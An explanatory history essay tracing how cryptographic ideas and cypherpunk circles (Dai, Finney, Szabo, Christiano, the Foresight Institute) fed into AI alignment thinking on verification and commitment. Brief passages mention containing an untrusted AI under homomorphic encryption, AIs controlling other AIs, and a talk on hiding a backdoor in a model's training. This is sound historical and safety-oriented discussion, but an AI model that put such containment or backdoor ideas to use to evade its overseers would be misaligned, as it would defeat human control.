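# How cryptography and cypherpunk ideas shaped AI alignment's thinking on verification and commitment

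## Which ideas from cryptography are at issue?

Cryptography began as the study of secret writing. Since the 1970s it has also covered how people can deal with each other when they do not trust each other or the network between them. Its methods let someone check a claim without taking the speaker's word for it, fix a statement so that its author cannot alter it undetected, or compute a result from data that the owners keep private. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser (2026) writes in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* that people, businesses and governments can interact securely without *unconditional* trust in one another. From the 1990s on, people who knew these methods brought them into discussions of advanced AI.

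AI alignment is the field that tries to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers or users intend. Verification matters to the field because an AI system may produce a plan or a piece of code that no person has the time or skill to check line by line, and a developer may make claims about a model that outsiders cannot inspect. Commitment matters because AIs, companies and governments may all gain from making deals, but a deal is worth little if either side can back out without the other noticing. Cryptographers had worked on both problems for decades, on the assumption that any party might cheat.

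### One-way functions and signatures

Most of cryptography depends on tasks that are easy in one direction and hard in the other. A computer can multiply two large prime numbers quickly, but as far as anyone knows, recovering the primes from the product is very slow. *Coin Flipping by Telephone* (Blum, 1981) defines a one-way function as one that a computer can evaluate efficiently but cannot invert efficiently, except on a negligible fraction of values. Nobody has proved that factoring is hard, so a guarantee that depends on it holds only under a hardness assumption, an unproved belief that some computation takes too long to carry out.

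Such assumptions go out of date. Blum assumed that nobody using 1980 technology could factor the product of two 80-digit primes within five years, even with 1,000 Cray-1 supercomputers working in parallel. He gave his protocol a five-year statute of limitations because he did not expect the factors to stay hidden longer. AI systems now help find new attacks on such assumptions, though Goldwasser judges that the foundations still hold.

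One-way functions make digital signatures possible. A signer, Alice, holds a private key and publishes a matching public key. She computes a number, the signature, from a message and her private key, and anyone with the public key can check it against the message. If someone changes a letter of the message, the check fails. To forge a signature, an attacker would have to solve a problem such as factoring. Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman suggested the idea in 1976, and Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman published a working scheme, RSA, two years later. A signature ties a message to a key, but somebody still has to vouch that the key belongs to Alice.

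### A coin flip by message

Blum's paper opens with Alice and Bob, who have just divorced, live in different cities and want to flip a coin by telephone to decide who gets the car. If Bob calls heads and Alice reports that he lost, he can't check whether she is telling the truth. They need a cryptographic commitment, a published value that fixes a hidden message so that its author can reveal it later but not change it. Today people usually make one with a hash function, which turns a message of any length into a short string. Nobody can feasibly work back from the string to the message or find two messages that give the same string.

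1. Alice secretly picks heads or tails, adds a long random number, hashes the two together and sends Bob the hash.
2. Bob, who has seen only the hash, calls heads or tails.
3. Alice sends her pick and the random number. Bob hashes them himself and compares the result with what she sent at the start. If the two match and his call equals her pick, he gets the car.

Bob cannot cheat because the hash gives him no usable hint about Alice's pick, a property cryptographers call hiding. Without the random number, he could hash the words "heads" and "tails" himself and see which one matches. Alice cannot switch her pick after hearing Bob's call, a property called binding. She would need another random number that gives the same hash when joined to the other word, and finding one is infeasible.

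Blum himself used squares, and his version makes it easier to see what each protection depends on. Bob picks two secret primes and sends Alice their product *n*, which is 21 in this toy case. Alice picks a number, say 5, squares it, divides by 21 and sends Bob the remainder, which is 4. The numbers 2, 16 and 19 would also give 4. These four roots fall into two groups, 5 and 16 in one and 2 and 19 in the other, according to a label (the Jacobi symbol) that anyone can quickly compute for a given root. Bob's call is a guess at the label of Alice's number. Since 4 fits both groups equally well, he can do no better than chance, even with unlimited computing power.

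Alice's commitment is binding only under a hardness assumption. She could switch if she found a root in the other group, but anyone who knows both 5 and 2 can factor 21, because 5 − 2 = 3 and 5 + 2 = 7 are the secret primes. For larger numbers, the sum and the difference each share a factor with *n*, which a computer can find at once. So with a 160-digit *n*, Alice can switch only if she can factor it.

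In every commitment made purely by exchanging messages in this way, at least one side's protection has to come from a hardness assumption. If the published value fits both answers equally well, Alice could open it either way if she had enough time to find the second opening. If the value fits only one answer, Bob could find that answer by trying every possibility if he had unlimited computing power.

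### Two meanings of "commitment"

Whatever hash function the protocol uses, it can't stop Alice from hanging up once she has heard the call and knows that she has lost. Blum therefore had the players sign their messages, so that a court could order them to finish or find one of them guilty of cheating. He made the judge's role so mechanical that a computer could perform it, and he let each player detect cheating without the court's help. But the design still includes the court as a trusted third party, meaning someone outside a deal, such as a bank, on whom all sides must rely.

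The word "commitment" has another sense in game theory and diplomacy, and Alice's hanging up shows why the difference matters. To make a strategic commitment is to bind oneself in advance to an action or a rule in a way that others can believe. A general who burns the bridge behind his army does this, since the enemy can see that the army cannot retreat. A strategic commitment works only if the other side knows about it beforehand, whereas a cryptographic commitment keeps its content hidden until the reveal.

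A cryptographic commitment also doesn't bind its maker to act in a particular way. Suppose a government writes "we will retaliate if attacked", publishes the hash and reveals the sentence a year later. Everyone can then verify that the government chose those words a year earlier, but they have no more reason than before to think it will retaliate. To turn the hash into a strategic commitment, the government would need a way to enforce its promise, such as a court with power over it, a deposit that it loses if it breaks its word, or a machine that carries out the rule and that the other side can inspect. Later writers on AI sometimes move from the cryptographic sense of "commitment" to the strategic one without supplying any means of enforcement.

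### Interactive proofs

A mathematical proof is normally a text that a reader checks. *The Knowledge Complexity of Interactive Proof Systems* (Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff, 1989) turned it into a conversation. In an interactive proof, a verifier questions an untrusted prover and accepts false claims only rarely. The prover can have unlimited computing power, but the verifier gets only polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length, which is the usual stand-in for "practical". The verifier doesn't need to know what program the prover runs and has to trust only its own coin tosses.

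In one of their examples, which again uses squares, Alice, the prover, claims that a number *y* is not a square modulo *n*: no whole number, when squared and divided by *n*, leaves the remainder *y*. Bob has no quick way to work this out himself when *n* is large and its factors are secret. So he picks a random number *z* and flips a coin that Alice cannot see. He sends her the remainder of *z*² on heads or *z*²*y* on tails, and asks her which it was. If her claim is true, one kind of message is a square and the other is not, and she has the computing power to tell them apart. If her claim is false, both kinds are random squares with the same distribution, so no amount of computing power helps and she guesses right half the time. The probability that she answers *k* questions correctly when her claim is false is 1/2*ᵏ*, so Bob can test a claim that he could not have worked out himself.

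*Proofs that Yield Nothing But Their Validity*, by Goldreich, Micali and Wigderson, gives the two conditions that define such a system. Completeness means that if the claim is true, the honest prover convinces the verifier with very high probability. Soundness means that if the claim is false, no prover fools the verifier except with very small probability, whatever strategy it follows. This holds even if the prover is far more capable than the verifier, which is a large part of the appeal of soundness to people who worry about overseeing advanced AI. Formally, the chance of error on inputs of length *m* must fall below 1/*m*ᶜ for every constant *c* once *m* is large enough, but it never reaches zero. Blum (1986), in *How to Prove a Theorem So No One Else Can Claim It*, calls the evidence "highly convincing (but not absolutely certain)".

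### Zero-knowledge proofs

Bob's test may reveal more than it should. A dishonest Bob could skip the coin flip and send the number 42. He would then learn from Alice's answer whether 42 is a square modulo *n*, which he may have had no way to work out alone. Goldwasser and her co-authors therefore built a different protocol that proves the same claim without this leak. A zero-knowledge proof convinces a checker that a statement is true and reveals nothing else, even if the checker breaks the rules.

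The standard illustration comes from *How to Explain Zero-Knowledge Protocols to Your Children*, by Quisquater, Guillou and Berson. A cave forks into two passages that look like dead ends, but a hidden door joins them at the far end and opens to magic words. Mick Ali wants to show a television reporter that he knows the words without telling her what they are. He goes in alone and walks down one of the passages. The reporter then comes as far as the fork, flips a coin and calls out which passage he must come out of. If Mick knows the words, he can always obey, going through the door when he has to. An impostor can obey only if he happened to start down the passage she calls, which has a probability of 1/2.

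One success proves little, so they repeat the scene. An impostor has a 1/2 chance of surviving each round, so the chance of surviving 20 rounds is (1/2)²⁰, or about one in a million. In the story they play 40 rounds, which lowers the chance to about one in a trillion. Soundness means that an impostor will almost certainly fail, and completeness means that the real Mick will always succeed.

The reporter learns nothing about the words, because a rival who doesn't know them could make an equally convincing tape. A rival reporter whom Mick has turned down could hire an actor who looks like Mick and film the same scenes. About half would go wrong, because the actor cannot pass through the door, and the rival would cut those, leaving a run of 40 successes that a court cannot tell from the genuine recording. The fake contains no information about the words, so neither does a genuine tape that looks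 exactly the same. The formal definition likewise requires that for every verifier, even a dishonest one, an efficient program (a simulator) can produce a practically indistinguishable record of the conversation without ever talking to the prover.

Because a tape can be faked, the first reporter also cannot use her recording to convince anyone else. She was convinced because she knew that her own coin flips were honest, which someone who only watches the recording cannot know. The rival and the actor could even have agreed on a list of "random" calls in advance. A third party who wants assurance must therefore supply its own unpredictable questions or have good reason to think that someone else did.

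Goldreich and his co-authors showed that, if secure encryption exists, every statement in the class NP has a zero-knowledge proof. NP contains, roughly, every claim that has a short, easily checked proof. Someone who has solved a huge logic puzzle can thus prove that a solution exists without revealing any part of it. Protocols often require one party to convince another of some fact, and Goldwasser and colleagues wanted a zero-knowledge proof to replace "an angel" or trusted person who could vouch for it.

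### Computing on data that others cannot see

Fully homomorphic encryption allows any computation on data while the data stay encrypted. The basic form of RSA has a limited version of this property, since multiplying an encryption of 3 by an encryption of 5 gives an encryption of 15. A *fully* homomorphic scheme supports both addition and multiplication, which are enough to build any computation. The owner of some data can then encrypt them, have a stranger's server run the computation, and decrypt the answer, while the server's operator learns neither the data nor the answer. The method does not by itself prove that the operator ran the right computation.

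Secure multi-party computation lets several parties compute a joint result without showing each other their inputs. Andrew Yao introduced the problem in 1982 with two millionaires who want to learn which of them is richer without disclosing their wealth. Computing a sum is easier than making a comparison and illustrates the principle. Suppose three colleagues want to know their average salary. Each splits their salary into three random numbers that add up to it, keeps one, and gives one to each of the others. Each then adds up the three numbers they hold and announces the total. The three totals add up to the sum of the salaries, so the colleagues can calculate the average without seeing each other's salaries.

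Nick Szabo, a computer scientist who writes about digital contracts, compared this technique in *The God Protocols* (1997) to a deity who takes everyone's inputs in confidence and returns only the result. He also noted that the protocols of the time were very slow, in some cases needing a network message for every arithmetic operation, and that designers had to trade privacy and fairness against robustness when participants dropped out or misbehaved. He added that the protocol does only what its algorithm specifies, so it cannot replace a human intermediary who contributes insight or knowledge. Faster computers would not remove this last limit, which is a serious problem for any plan to check something as hard to specify as whether an AI system behaves well.

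A trusted execution environment instead uses hardware, a part of the processor isolated from the rest of the machine and from its operator. Someone who rents a server can run a program there on private data, and the server's owner can neither read the program's memory nor alter the program unnoticed. The guarantee comes from the chip's design, so users depend on the manufacturer and on attackers failing to break the chip.

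Remote attestation lets an outsider find out from a distance what such a machine is running. As a program loads, the hardware computes a hash of it and signs the hash with a key that the outsider can trace to the manufacturer. The outsider checks the signature and compares the hash with that of code they have read. Szabo (2001), in *Trusted Third Parties Are Security Holes*, saw great promise in using this on servers, and pointed to a digital-money system that the programmer Hal Finney had built on a secure processor card. Finney's users still had to trust the card's maker, but the maker did not run the server. Attestation identifies the code that was loaded, but readers must use other means to determine whether that code does what they hope.

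### Trusted third parties and the cypherpunks

Szabo's objection to trusted third parties came partly from experience. He had helped to build a certificate authority, a body that vouches for the link between a public key and its owner. Designers of secure e-mail and web protocols had assumed that such bodies would exist. He wrote that the authority was by far the most expensive component, with Verisign, the leading firm, charging several hundred dollars for a certificate when the security software itself cost a few dollars. Free certificates have since weakened the complaint about price, but browser users still depend on the authority's honesty and competence. Szabo recommended replacing "trusts" with "is vulnerable to", as others had proposed, so that a trusted third party would be described as a party to whom everyone is vulnerable.

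The cypherpunks had political reasons for wanting to remove such parties. They were activists and programmers, organised around a mailing list, who wanted cryptography instead of law to secure privacy and freedom. According to *Cypherpunk* (Ramiro and de Queiroz, 2022), the group formed in 1992, when Timothy May, a former Intel employee, and Eric Hughes began holding meetings of cryptographers, engineers and hackers. They drew on the cryptographer David Chaum, who had warned in 1985 that computers were laying the foundation for a "dossier society" in which firms and officials could infer people's habits from their purchases. John Gilmore, another early figure, wanted privacy guaranteed "with physics and mathematics, not with laws". The list had nearly a thousand members in the 1990s, and their politics ranged from anarcho-capitalist to socialist, so it is unsafe to assume they all shared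 one doctrine.

In *A Cypherpunk's Manifesto*, Hughes (1993) made the core argument that people cannot expect governments and corporations to grant them privacy out of kindness, because those organisations benefit from talking about them. He concluded that people must build the systems to protect their privacy themselves, using encryption, digital signatures and electronic money. Others, including Wei Dai in his 1998 b-money proposal, extended this reasoning from privacy to contracts and their enforcement.

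Szabo later called the broader aim trust minimisation, meaning the design of systems whose users must rely on as few people and components as possible. In his *Money, Blockchains, and Social Scalability*, the term covers vulnerability to other participants as well as to outsiders and intermediaries, and he insists that no institution or technology is fully trustless. Encryption, for example, protects an e-mail from eavesdroppers but does not stop the recipient from forwarding it. In the 2001 essay he had counted credit-card companies and product-testing laboratories among the institutions on which the economy depends, and he had not called for abolishing existing intermediaries. In his view, designers more often succeed in replacing one complex and costly third party with a few simpler ones plus some mathematics than in replacing an institution entirely with mathematics. Users then have to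 judge how far they can rely on the simpler third parties.

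## Who brought these ideas into AI alignment?

Several of the people who first wrote about the dangers of advanced AI used the same mailing lists as the cypherpunks, and a few were cypherpunks themselves. The evidence of influence is much better for some people than for others, so the documents don't show that AI alignment grew out of the movement.

Evidence of who brought these ideas into AI alignment comes in three grades. The strongest is a person's statement that cryptography shaped their work on AI, although people can misremember their motives. The next is a text about AI that uses a term or mechanism cryptographers had already worked out. This is stronger evidence when the mechanism is distinctive than when two people could easily have thought of it separately. The weakest is membership in the same group, which shows only that two people could have exchanged ideas.

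### The mailing lists

The Extropians were technology optimists of the 1990s who discussed life extension, nanotechnology and machine intelligence. *An interactive version of the extropians mailing list* reproduces Wikipedia's list of notable members, which includes Wei Dai, Hal Finney, Nick Szabo, the economist Robin Hanson and Eric Drexler, who popularised nanotechnology. It also includes Eliezer Yudkowsky, who later co-founded the Singularity Institute, an early AI-risk organisation. But the original archive holds about 130,000 messages from some 2,000 authors, on subjects from Mars to cryonics, so two people could post there for years without reading each other.

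Other forums followed. In *LIST: Singularitarians*, Yudkowsky (1999) called the Extropians list "the original parent" of a list he was starting. The dates below come mainly from *Timeline of the rationality community* and *Timeline of Wei Dai publications*.

| Forum | Began | Main subjects | Some of the people who wrote there |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cypherpunks | 1992 | Privacy, cryptography, digital cash | May, Hughes, Finney, Dai |
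| Extropians | 1990s | Future technology | Finney, Szabo, Hanson, Drexler, Yudkowsky, Dai |
| everything-list | 1998 | The idea that all possible universes exist | Dai, Finney, May |
| SL4 | 2000 | Superintelligent AI, risks to humanity's survival | Yudkowsky, Dai |
| Overcoming Bias (blog) | 2006 | Errors in human reasoning | Hanson, Yudkowsky, Finney |
| LessWrong | 2009 | Rationality, decision theory, AI risk | Yudkowsky, Dai, Paul Christiano |

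Even direct contact between two members often had nothing to do with cryptography. When Finney and Hanson (1998) debated the Singularity on the Extropians list, they argued about economic growth and how fast society could absorb new ideas. Memories of who belonged to which group are also unreliable. *My Recollection of How This All Got Started*, a memoir by someone who followed the community from Extropians to LessWrong, names Finney, Hanson and Drexler among the prominent figures of the SL4 period, but the writer admits to being unsure who was on the list.

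### Wei Dai's account

Dai (2025), the programmer who proposed b-money, recalls in *Trying to understand my own cognitive edge* that he started to worry about an eventual AI takeover as a first-year computer science student, after reading Vernor Vinge's novel *A Fire Upon the Deep*. He assumed that smarter and harder-working people would take up AI safety, so he did not take a course in AI. He chose applied cryptography instead, hoping to reduce the risk "from the periphery" by making computer networks more secure. In 1995 he released Crypto++, which he describes as the first general-purpose open-source library of cryptographic code, and he lists AI risk among his motives for writing it.

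The release can be dated from Dai's announcement of version 1.1 to the Cypherpunks list on 4 November 1995, but the account of his motive relies on what he remembered thirty years later. The titles of his old posts give that account a little support. In November 2001 he started an Extropians thread called "the Blight not evil?", referring to the hostile superintelligence in Vinge's novel.

Dai says cryptography gave him the habit of suspecting his own ideas. In that field, he writes, people quickly suffer for overconfidence. A proof of security is often unavailable or starts from a wrong assumption, and a flaw may be very hard to find but impossible to deny once someone points it out. Designers who want to avoid public humiliation therefore have to attack their own designs before anyone else does. He had made the same point more briefly two years earlier. He offers his time in cryptography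 as a probable explanation of his judgment, along with his independence from employers, but he isn't confident that a few years in the field would do the same for others.

The stated influence is on a way of working, not on any particular proposal. Evidence of influence on the proposals has to come from his own writing, which at first kept his subjects largely separate. In September 1997 he wrote to the Cypherpunks about a possible ban on cryptography. Two days later he asked the Extropians a question about probability and copied minds, and two days after that he posted to Cypherpunks again, about digital pseudonyms. A clear borrowing appears in 2008, when he started a thread on SL4 called "prove your source code", about how one AI could show another what program it runs.

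By Dai's account, other cypherpunks found b-money interesting but did little to develop it, and Finney was perhaps his most attentive reader in the years before LessWrong. Szabo independently devised a similar currency, bit gold, at nearly the same time as b-money. He and Dai later disagreed about whether security work could replace work on an AI's goals.

### Where updateless decision theory came from

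Updateless decision theory, Dai's best-known contribution to AI alignment, looks at first like a product of his cypherpunk years. Under this theory, an agent chooses a rule for turning observations into actions. It chooses as if it had not yet observed anything, picking the rule that would have the best consequences across all the situations it might face. The agent then follows that rule even if an observation shows that another action would have better consequences in its actual situation.

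An agent like this behaves as though it had made a strategic commitment, binding itself in advance. But Dai traces the theory to puzzles about anthropic reasoning, which is reasoning from the fact that one exists as a particular observer, or as one of several copies. The standard example is Sleeping Beauty. Experimenters put her to sleep and toss a fair coin. They wake her once if it lands heads and twice if it lands tails, and they erase her memory of the first waking. When she wakes, what probability should she give to heads? Some philosophers answer 1/2 and others 1/3.

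In *no need for anthropic reasoning*, Dai (2001) proposed a way to make decisions without such reasoning. He imagined an oracle that answers people's questions to promote some goal. For each possible answer, it works out what would happen if every instance of itself, in every possible world, gave that answer. It then gives the answer that best promotes the goal. People could decide in the same way.

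Suppose at each waking Beauty may take a bet that loses her $3 if the coin landed heads and wins her $2 if it landed tails. If she always accepts, she loses $3 on heads and wins $4 over two wakings on tails. Each outcome has a probability of 1/2, so she gains 50 cents on average and should accept. She can work this out without deciding how likely heads is at the present waking. If she had settled on 1/2 and counted only that waking, she would have expected to lose 50 cents and refused.

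Dai's first version was more complicated than the later theory, partly because he added machinery to stop his procedure from cooperating with an exact copy of itself in the prisoner's dilemma. In this game, each of two players does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. The conventional view was that a rational player defects in a single round, so Dai treated the cooperation as a fault. Yudkowsky later hinted to him that cooperation could be rational. Dai also saw that his old idea fitted a puzzle Vladimir Nesov was discussing on LessWrong, and he looked for a simple formulation that would cover all the known problems. He posted the result in August 2009 as *Towards a New Decision Theory*.

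Dai has consistently traced UDT to philosophical problems, without mentioning cryptography. His 2012 post *List of Problems That Motivated UDT* begins with Sleeping Beauty, and in a later comment on *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever* he again called anthropic reasoning his original reason for thinking in this direction. Cryptography may still have influenced him indirectly. He had posted about game theory on the Cypherpunks list in 1996, and in the 2009 post he asked readers to imagine being an AI with access to its own source code, a year after his thread on proving source code. But this influence is an inference from his background and other writing.

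### Two cypherpunks read Dai's decision theory

In July 2002, Finney was about 100 pages into James Joyce's *Foundations of Causal Decision Theory*, which Dai had recommended. In *Re: being inside a universe*, Finney (2002) told everything-list that he had not known what decision theory was and had thought it trivial because one simply picks the best outcome.

Finney learned from the book that decision theorists disagree about Newcomb's problem, in which a player may take one box or two, and taking only one is a sign that it holds more money. Evidential decision theorists take one box for that reason, while causal decision theorists take both because their choice cannot change how much money is already there. Finney had always favoured one box, though he thought Joyce made a good case for two. He then tried to apply the theory to a person who will be duplicated, with something good happening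 to one copy and something bad to the other, and was unsure how much it helped.

In another message, Finney reasoned that believing in many worlds could change what a rational person does, if the person cares about the whole set of worlds and not about each one separately. This is close to Dai's thinking, but Dai says Finney either could not follow the early updateless idea or did not appreciate it. Dai blames the complexity of his first version.

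Finney had more success spreading another of Dai's ideas, UDASSA, which combines algorithmic information theory with anthropic reasoning. Finney (2005) presented it to the list in *UD + ASSA*, and his *Summary of UDASSA* credits Dai among others. The theory treats each moment of someone's experience as a string of information and weights it by the probability that a computer fed a random program would produce that string. Roughly, if the shortest program that produces the string is *K* bits long, its weight is 1/2*ᴷ*, and you should expect to find yourself in a moment with a high weight.

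Timothy May, who helped found the cypherpunks, also read Dai's decision theory but was not persuaded. Dai had asked whether a rational person could consider what happens in other branches of a quantum multiverse. In *Quantum Decision Theory*, May (2003) answered that no branch can affect another, so causal decision theory gives no reason to consider other branches. He asked Dai for better examples.

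### The Foresight Institute

Drexler and Christine Peterson co-founded the Foresight Institute, a nonprofit that promotes long-term technologies, in the mid-1980s. The institute has sustained one line of thought since then. In 1986 Drexler suggested that AI systems could control other AI systems. In 1988 he and Mark Miller, a computer scientist who designs secure programming languages, wrote about market-like systems of software. *Cyber, Nano, and AGI Risks* (2017), by Peterson, Miller and Duettmann, drew on both ideas for a proposal about advanced AI.

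They start from the claim that civilisation is already a superintelligence, made up of people, institutions and programs that make requests of one another, mostly by consent. They would rather add many AIs with different goals to this arrangement, none able to dominate, than try to build a single AI with perfect goals. The proposal fails if an AI can break into the computers that enforce the rules, so it depends on secure computing.

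Much of the security they have in mind is not cryptographic. They favour capability-based security, a technique from the 1960s in which a program can use a file or a network connection only if it has received an unforgeable reference to it. They cite seL4 as a model of good software. It is an operating-system kernel whose developers have proved mathematically that it meets a security specification.

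Peterson and colleagues argue that formal security of this kind does not depend on how intelligent the attacker is. That is correct for whatever the proof covers, but the proof for seL4 assumes that the chip matches its formal model, and they themselves warn that a manufacturer may have built in a trap door. The argument also fits seL4 better than Bitcoin and Ethereum, which they hoped would produce robust software because thieves attack them constantly. Both depend on digital signatures, which assume that certain mathematical problems are too hard to solve, and a clever enough attacker might find a way to solve them.

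Slower performance is another obstacle. They estimate that developers rarely adopt a security mechanism that slows a system by even 3%, whereas the trustworthy processor they describe would reduce performance by at least a factor of ten.

Since then the institute has tried to recruit others. Miller chaired a workshop in San Francisco in October 2022. *Foresight Crypto, AI, and Security Workshop*, by Duettmann and King, lists Hanson and staff of OpenAI and Anthropic among the participants. Duettmann and King also complain that work combining cryptography, security and AI was underfunded and that specialists in each field were overlooking it, which suggests that these ideas did not yet dominate AI safety.

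Sixty people attended a second workshop at the Internet Archive in July 2023. *2023 Intelligent Cooperation Workshop* (Duettmann, Peterson and Miller, 2023) reports that Jan Leike of OpenAI presented the company's plan to spend 20% of its computing power on aligning superintelligence and invited the audience to find weaknesses in it. The report's summary of his talk mentions automated researchers, oversight methods and tests on deliberately misaligned models, but no cryptography. His attendance is therefore evidence only that he took part in the workshop, not that cryptography influenced his approach.

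Matjaz Leonardis of the University of Oxford came closer to actually borrowing these ideas, in a talk on how someone training a model could hide a back door in choices that look random. Foresight also launched a grant programme that year, with cryptography and security for AI as one of its areas.

### Paul Christiano

Of the people who brought these ideas into AI alignment, Paul Christiano most directly called himself a cryptographer. In 2010, before he helped develop the method of training AI systems from human feedback, he proposed on LessWrong running an untrusted AI under fully homomorphic encryption, so that it could not affect the outside world until someone applied the secret key. A reader objected that this assumed a reliable test of whether an AI is friendly, which looked like the harder problem. Christiano defended the work as a way to reduce what such a test must do, and added,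 "I am a cryptographer not an AI researcher". Another commenter described him more cautiously, as someone who read cryptography papers and spent a good deal of time designing protocols.

In this case, a statement and a visible borrowing support each other. The mechanism is also too distinctive to be a coincidence, since Craig Gentry had published the first fully homomorphic encryption scheme only in 2009, and Christiano referred to it by name.

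One of Christiano's posts also shows that similar ideas are not always a sign of influence. He published *Anthropics in a Tegmark Multiverse* on LessWrong in April 2011, when Dai was already a prominent writer there. He later added a note saying that the idea was "exactly the same as UDASSA as initially articulated by Wei Dai". According to the wiki page *UDASSA*, Dai had pointed this out in the comments and said he had since abandoned the approach in favour of updateless decision theory. Without that exchange, a historian would probably have assumed that Christiano took the idea from Dai.

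### Routes outside the mailing lists

AI researchers could learn some of the ideas in the previous section without going through any of these groups. Interactive proofs, for example, came from academic complexity theory, the study of how much time and memory a computation needs. Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff wrote for other theorists, and a student of theoretical computer science could learn the method from their work without having heard of the cypherpunks.

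Game theorists had their own work on commitment. Thomas Schelling analysed strategic commitment in *The Strategy of Conflict* in 1960, three decades before the Cypherpunks mailing list existed. In 2004, Moshe Tennenholtz coined the term "program equilibrium" for stable outcomes among programs that can read each other's code.

Nuclear arms control also predates the mailing lists, and its negotiators had long needed ways to check a rival's compliance. Peterson and colleagues looked to it for a precedent. They partly credit non-proliferation treaties, backed by monitoring, for the world's avoidance of nuclear war since 1945. But they note that nuclear activity is large enough for satellites to pick up useful evidence. A laboratory making biological weapons can be very small, so inspectors would need to watch far more of ordinary life to find one.

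To keep this from becoming mass surveillance, they suggest an automated network that shows people nothing unless it detects warning signs agreed in advance. They cite ThinThread, a system William Binney began at the US National Security Agency. It kept data on individuals encrypted unless a judge found probable cause. The agency cancelled it shortly before the 11 September 2001 attacks and eventually adopted a similar system without the encryption.

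## How did digital cash propose to enforce contracts without a court?

Blum's coin flip needed a judge to deal with a player who hung up. In the 1990s some designers of digital money tried to enforce contracts without one. If the software that keeps the accounts also holds a deposit from each party, it can take the deposit of whoever breaks the deal. Whether this works depends mostly on how the software can detect a breach.

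### Chaum's cash still needed a bank

An electronic banknote can be a random number that carries a bank's digital signature. If the bank sees the number when it signs, it can later work out where each customer spent the money. In *Blind Signatures for Untraceable Payments*, Chaum (1983) proposed a way for the bank to sign the number without seeing it.

In one version, the bank publishes a large number *n*. Only the bank knows the factors of *n*, so only the bank can take cube roots modulo *n*. Alice hashes her note number, multiplies the hash by *r*³ for some random *r*, and sends the product to the bank. The bank takes one dollar from her account and returns the cube root of the product, which is *r* times the cube root of the hash. Alice divides by *r* and has a valid signature on a note the bank has never seen. When a shopkeeper, Bob, deposits the note, the bank can check its own signature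 but cannot link the note to Alice.

The bank still had to issue the notes, redeem them and check each one against a list of those already spent, because a digital note is a number that anyone can copy. In *Achieving Electronic Privacy* (1992), Chaum considered that check too expensive for a purchase as small as a newspaper. He, Amos Fiat and Moni Naor designed notes that reveal the payer's account if she spends the same note twice. But this deters a payer only if the bank knows who she is. Hal Finney's explanation of the scheme in *Detecting Double Spending* begins with the user showing the bank her ID. And if a seller takes her money and never delivers the goods, she has only a signed receipt to show a court.

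### Wei Dai's b-money

*b-money* (November 1998) proposed a system for people whom no court could find. Dai argued that even a community of untraceable pseudonyms would need money and a way to enforce contracts, which governments had traditionally provided. In his design, each pseudonym is a public key, and every participant keeps a separate copy of everyone's accounts.

Someone creates money by broadcasting the solution to a computational problem that has no other use, and everyone credits the solver with the cost of the computing. If the work takes 100 hours of computer time, and those hours cost as much as three standard baskets of goods, the solver gets three units. Dai expected people to struggle to agree on the cost of computing, because it falls quickly and sometimes in secret, so he also suggested an auction. To pay Bob, Alice broadcasts a signed message, and everyone updates both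 balances if she has enough money.

Contracts use the same accounts.

1. The parties choose an arbitrator and state the most that each of them, including the arbitrator, would pay for defaulting. In Dai's sample, Alice promises to send Bob the solution to a problem and Bob promises to pay her 100 units. Alice risks 1,000 units, Bob 200 and the arbitrator 500.
2. All three sign the contract and broadcast it. Everyone moves the 1,700 units into a special account, which they label with a hash of the contract. If anyone has too little money, the contract never takes effect.
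3. If the parties agree on how the contract ended, they sign a message to that effect. Everyone then returns the deposits, adjusted for any reparations.
4. If they cannot agree even with the arbitrator's help, each broadcasts a proposed settlement and the evidence for it. Every participant then judges the case and changes their own copy of the accounts accordingly.

On his home page, Dai describes b-money as a way for pseudonymous users to enforce contracts "without outside help", but in the last step the whole community judges the dispute, and nothing makes its members reach the same verdict. If half of them give Alice's deposit to Bob and the other half return it to her, they no longer agree on who owns what. Aaron van Wirdum, in Bitcoin Magazine's *The Genesis Files*, cites this as the clearest sign that b-money had no robust way to reach consensus. Alice could also spend the same units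 twice by sending different messages to different parts of the network. To prevent this, Dai had to assume a broadcast channel that nobody could jam or delay, which is why he called the design impractical.

Dai therefore described another version in which only some participants, called servers, keep the accounts. Anyone making or receiving a payment checks with a random sample of servers that it went through. Each server posts a deposit that it can lose for misconduct and must regularly publish its records. Users check their own balances and make sure the total does not exceed the money created, so the servers cannot secretly create extra money even if they all collude. But Dai did not explain who would establish misconduct, or how. He never built the system, and later said he had become somewhat disillusioned with crypto-anarchy by the time he finished writing it up.

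### Szabo's smart contracts and bit gold

Dai relied on a jury, but Nick Szabo wanted to build an agreement's terms into the hardware or software that carries it out. He called such an agreement a smart contract and modeled it on the vending machine, which exchanges a drink for coins without a clerk or a judge. Breaking the machine open would cost a thief more than the coins inside are worth. He also imagined a car, bought on credit, whose electronic key returns to the bank's control if the buyer stops paying. He noted that the software should not do this while the car is going 75 miles per hour on the freeway, and somebody has to think of every such exception beforehand. In *Smart Contracts* he accepted that good design could reduce the need for courts and force but not remove it.

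In his 2001 essay on trusted third parties, Szabo advised designers to estimate what each third party will cost and what damage it could do before choosing the cryptography, because over time the code costs almost nothing by comparison. He conceded that no protocol is entirely free of trusted parties, so by his own argument every protocol has security holes. He also reported that consumers strongly resist owning things that a lender can switch off, which is a problem for the car he proposed.

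Bit gold was Szabo's plan for money without a central issuer. Solved puzzles would serve as coins, and a registry spread over many computers would record who owned them. Finney's system, which ran on a secure processor card, was a working version of bit gold.

### What Bitcoin and Ethereum achieved

Neither b-money nor bit gold had a tested way for strangers to agree on one ledger. The pseudonymous Satoshi Nakamoto supplied one. The *Wei Dai/Satoshi Nakamoto 2009 Bitcoin emails* include a draft summary, titled "Electronic Cash Without a Trusted Third Party", that Nakamoto sent to Dai in August 2008. In this design, computers compete to solve a puzzle built from recent payments and the previous solution. The winner adds those payments to a chain, and everyone treats the longest chain as the true record. To reverse an old payment, an attacker would have to redo its puzzle and all the later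 ones faster than everyone else can extend the chain. Users no longer depend on a bank, but they depend on honest participants having most of the computing power.

In *Bitcoin Is Worse Is Better* (2011), Gwern Branwen notes that all the components had existed for at least eight years when Bitcoin appeared. He thinks cryptographers missed the idea because they found it ugly to base security on brute computing power. Bitcoin may not descend from b-money. Nakamoto told Dai that Bitcoin expanded on his ideas, but had learned of b-money only from another cryptographer, Adam Back, and Dai believes Nakamoto designed Bitcoin independently.

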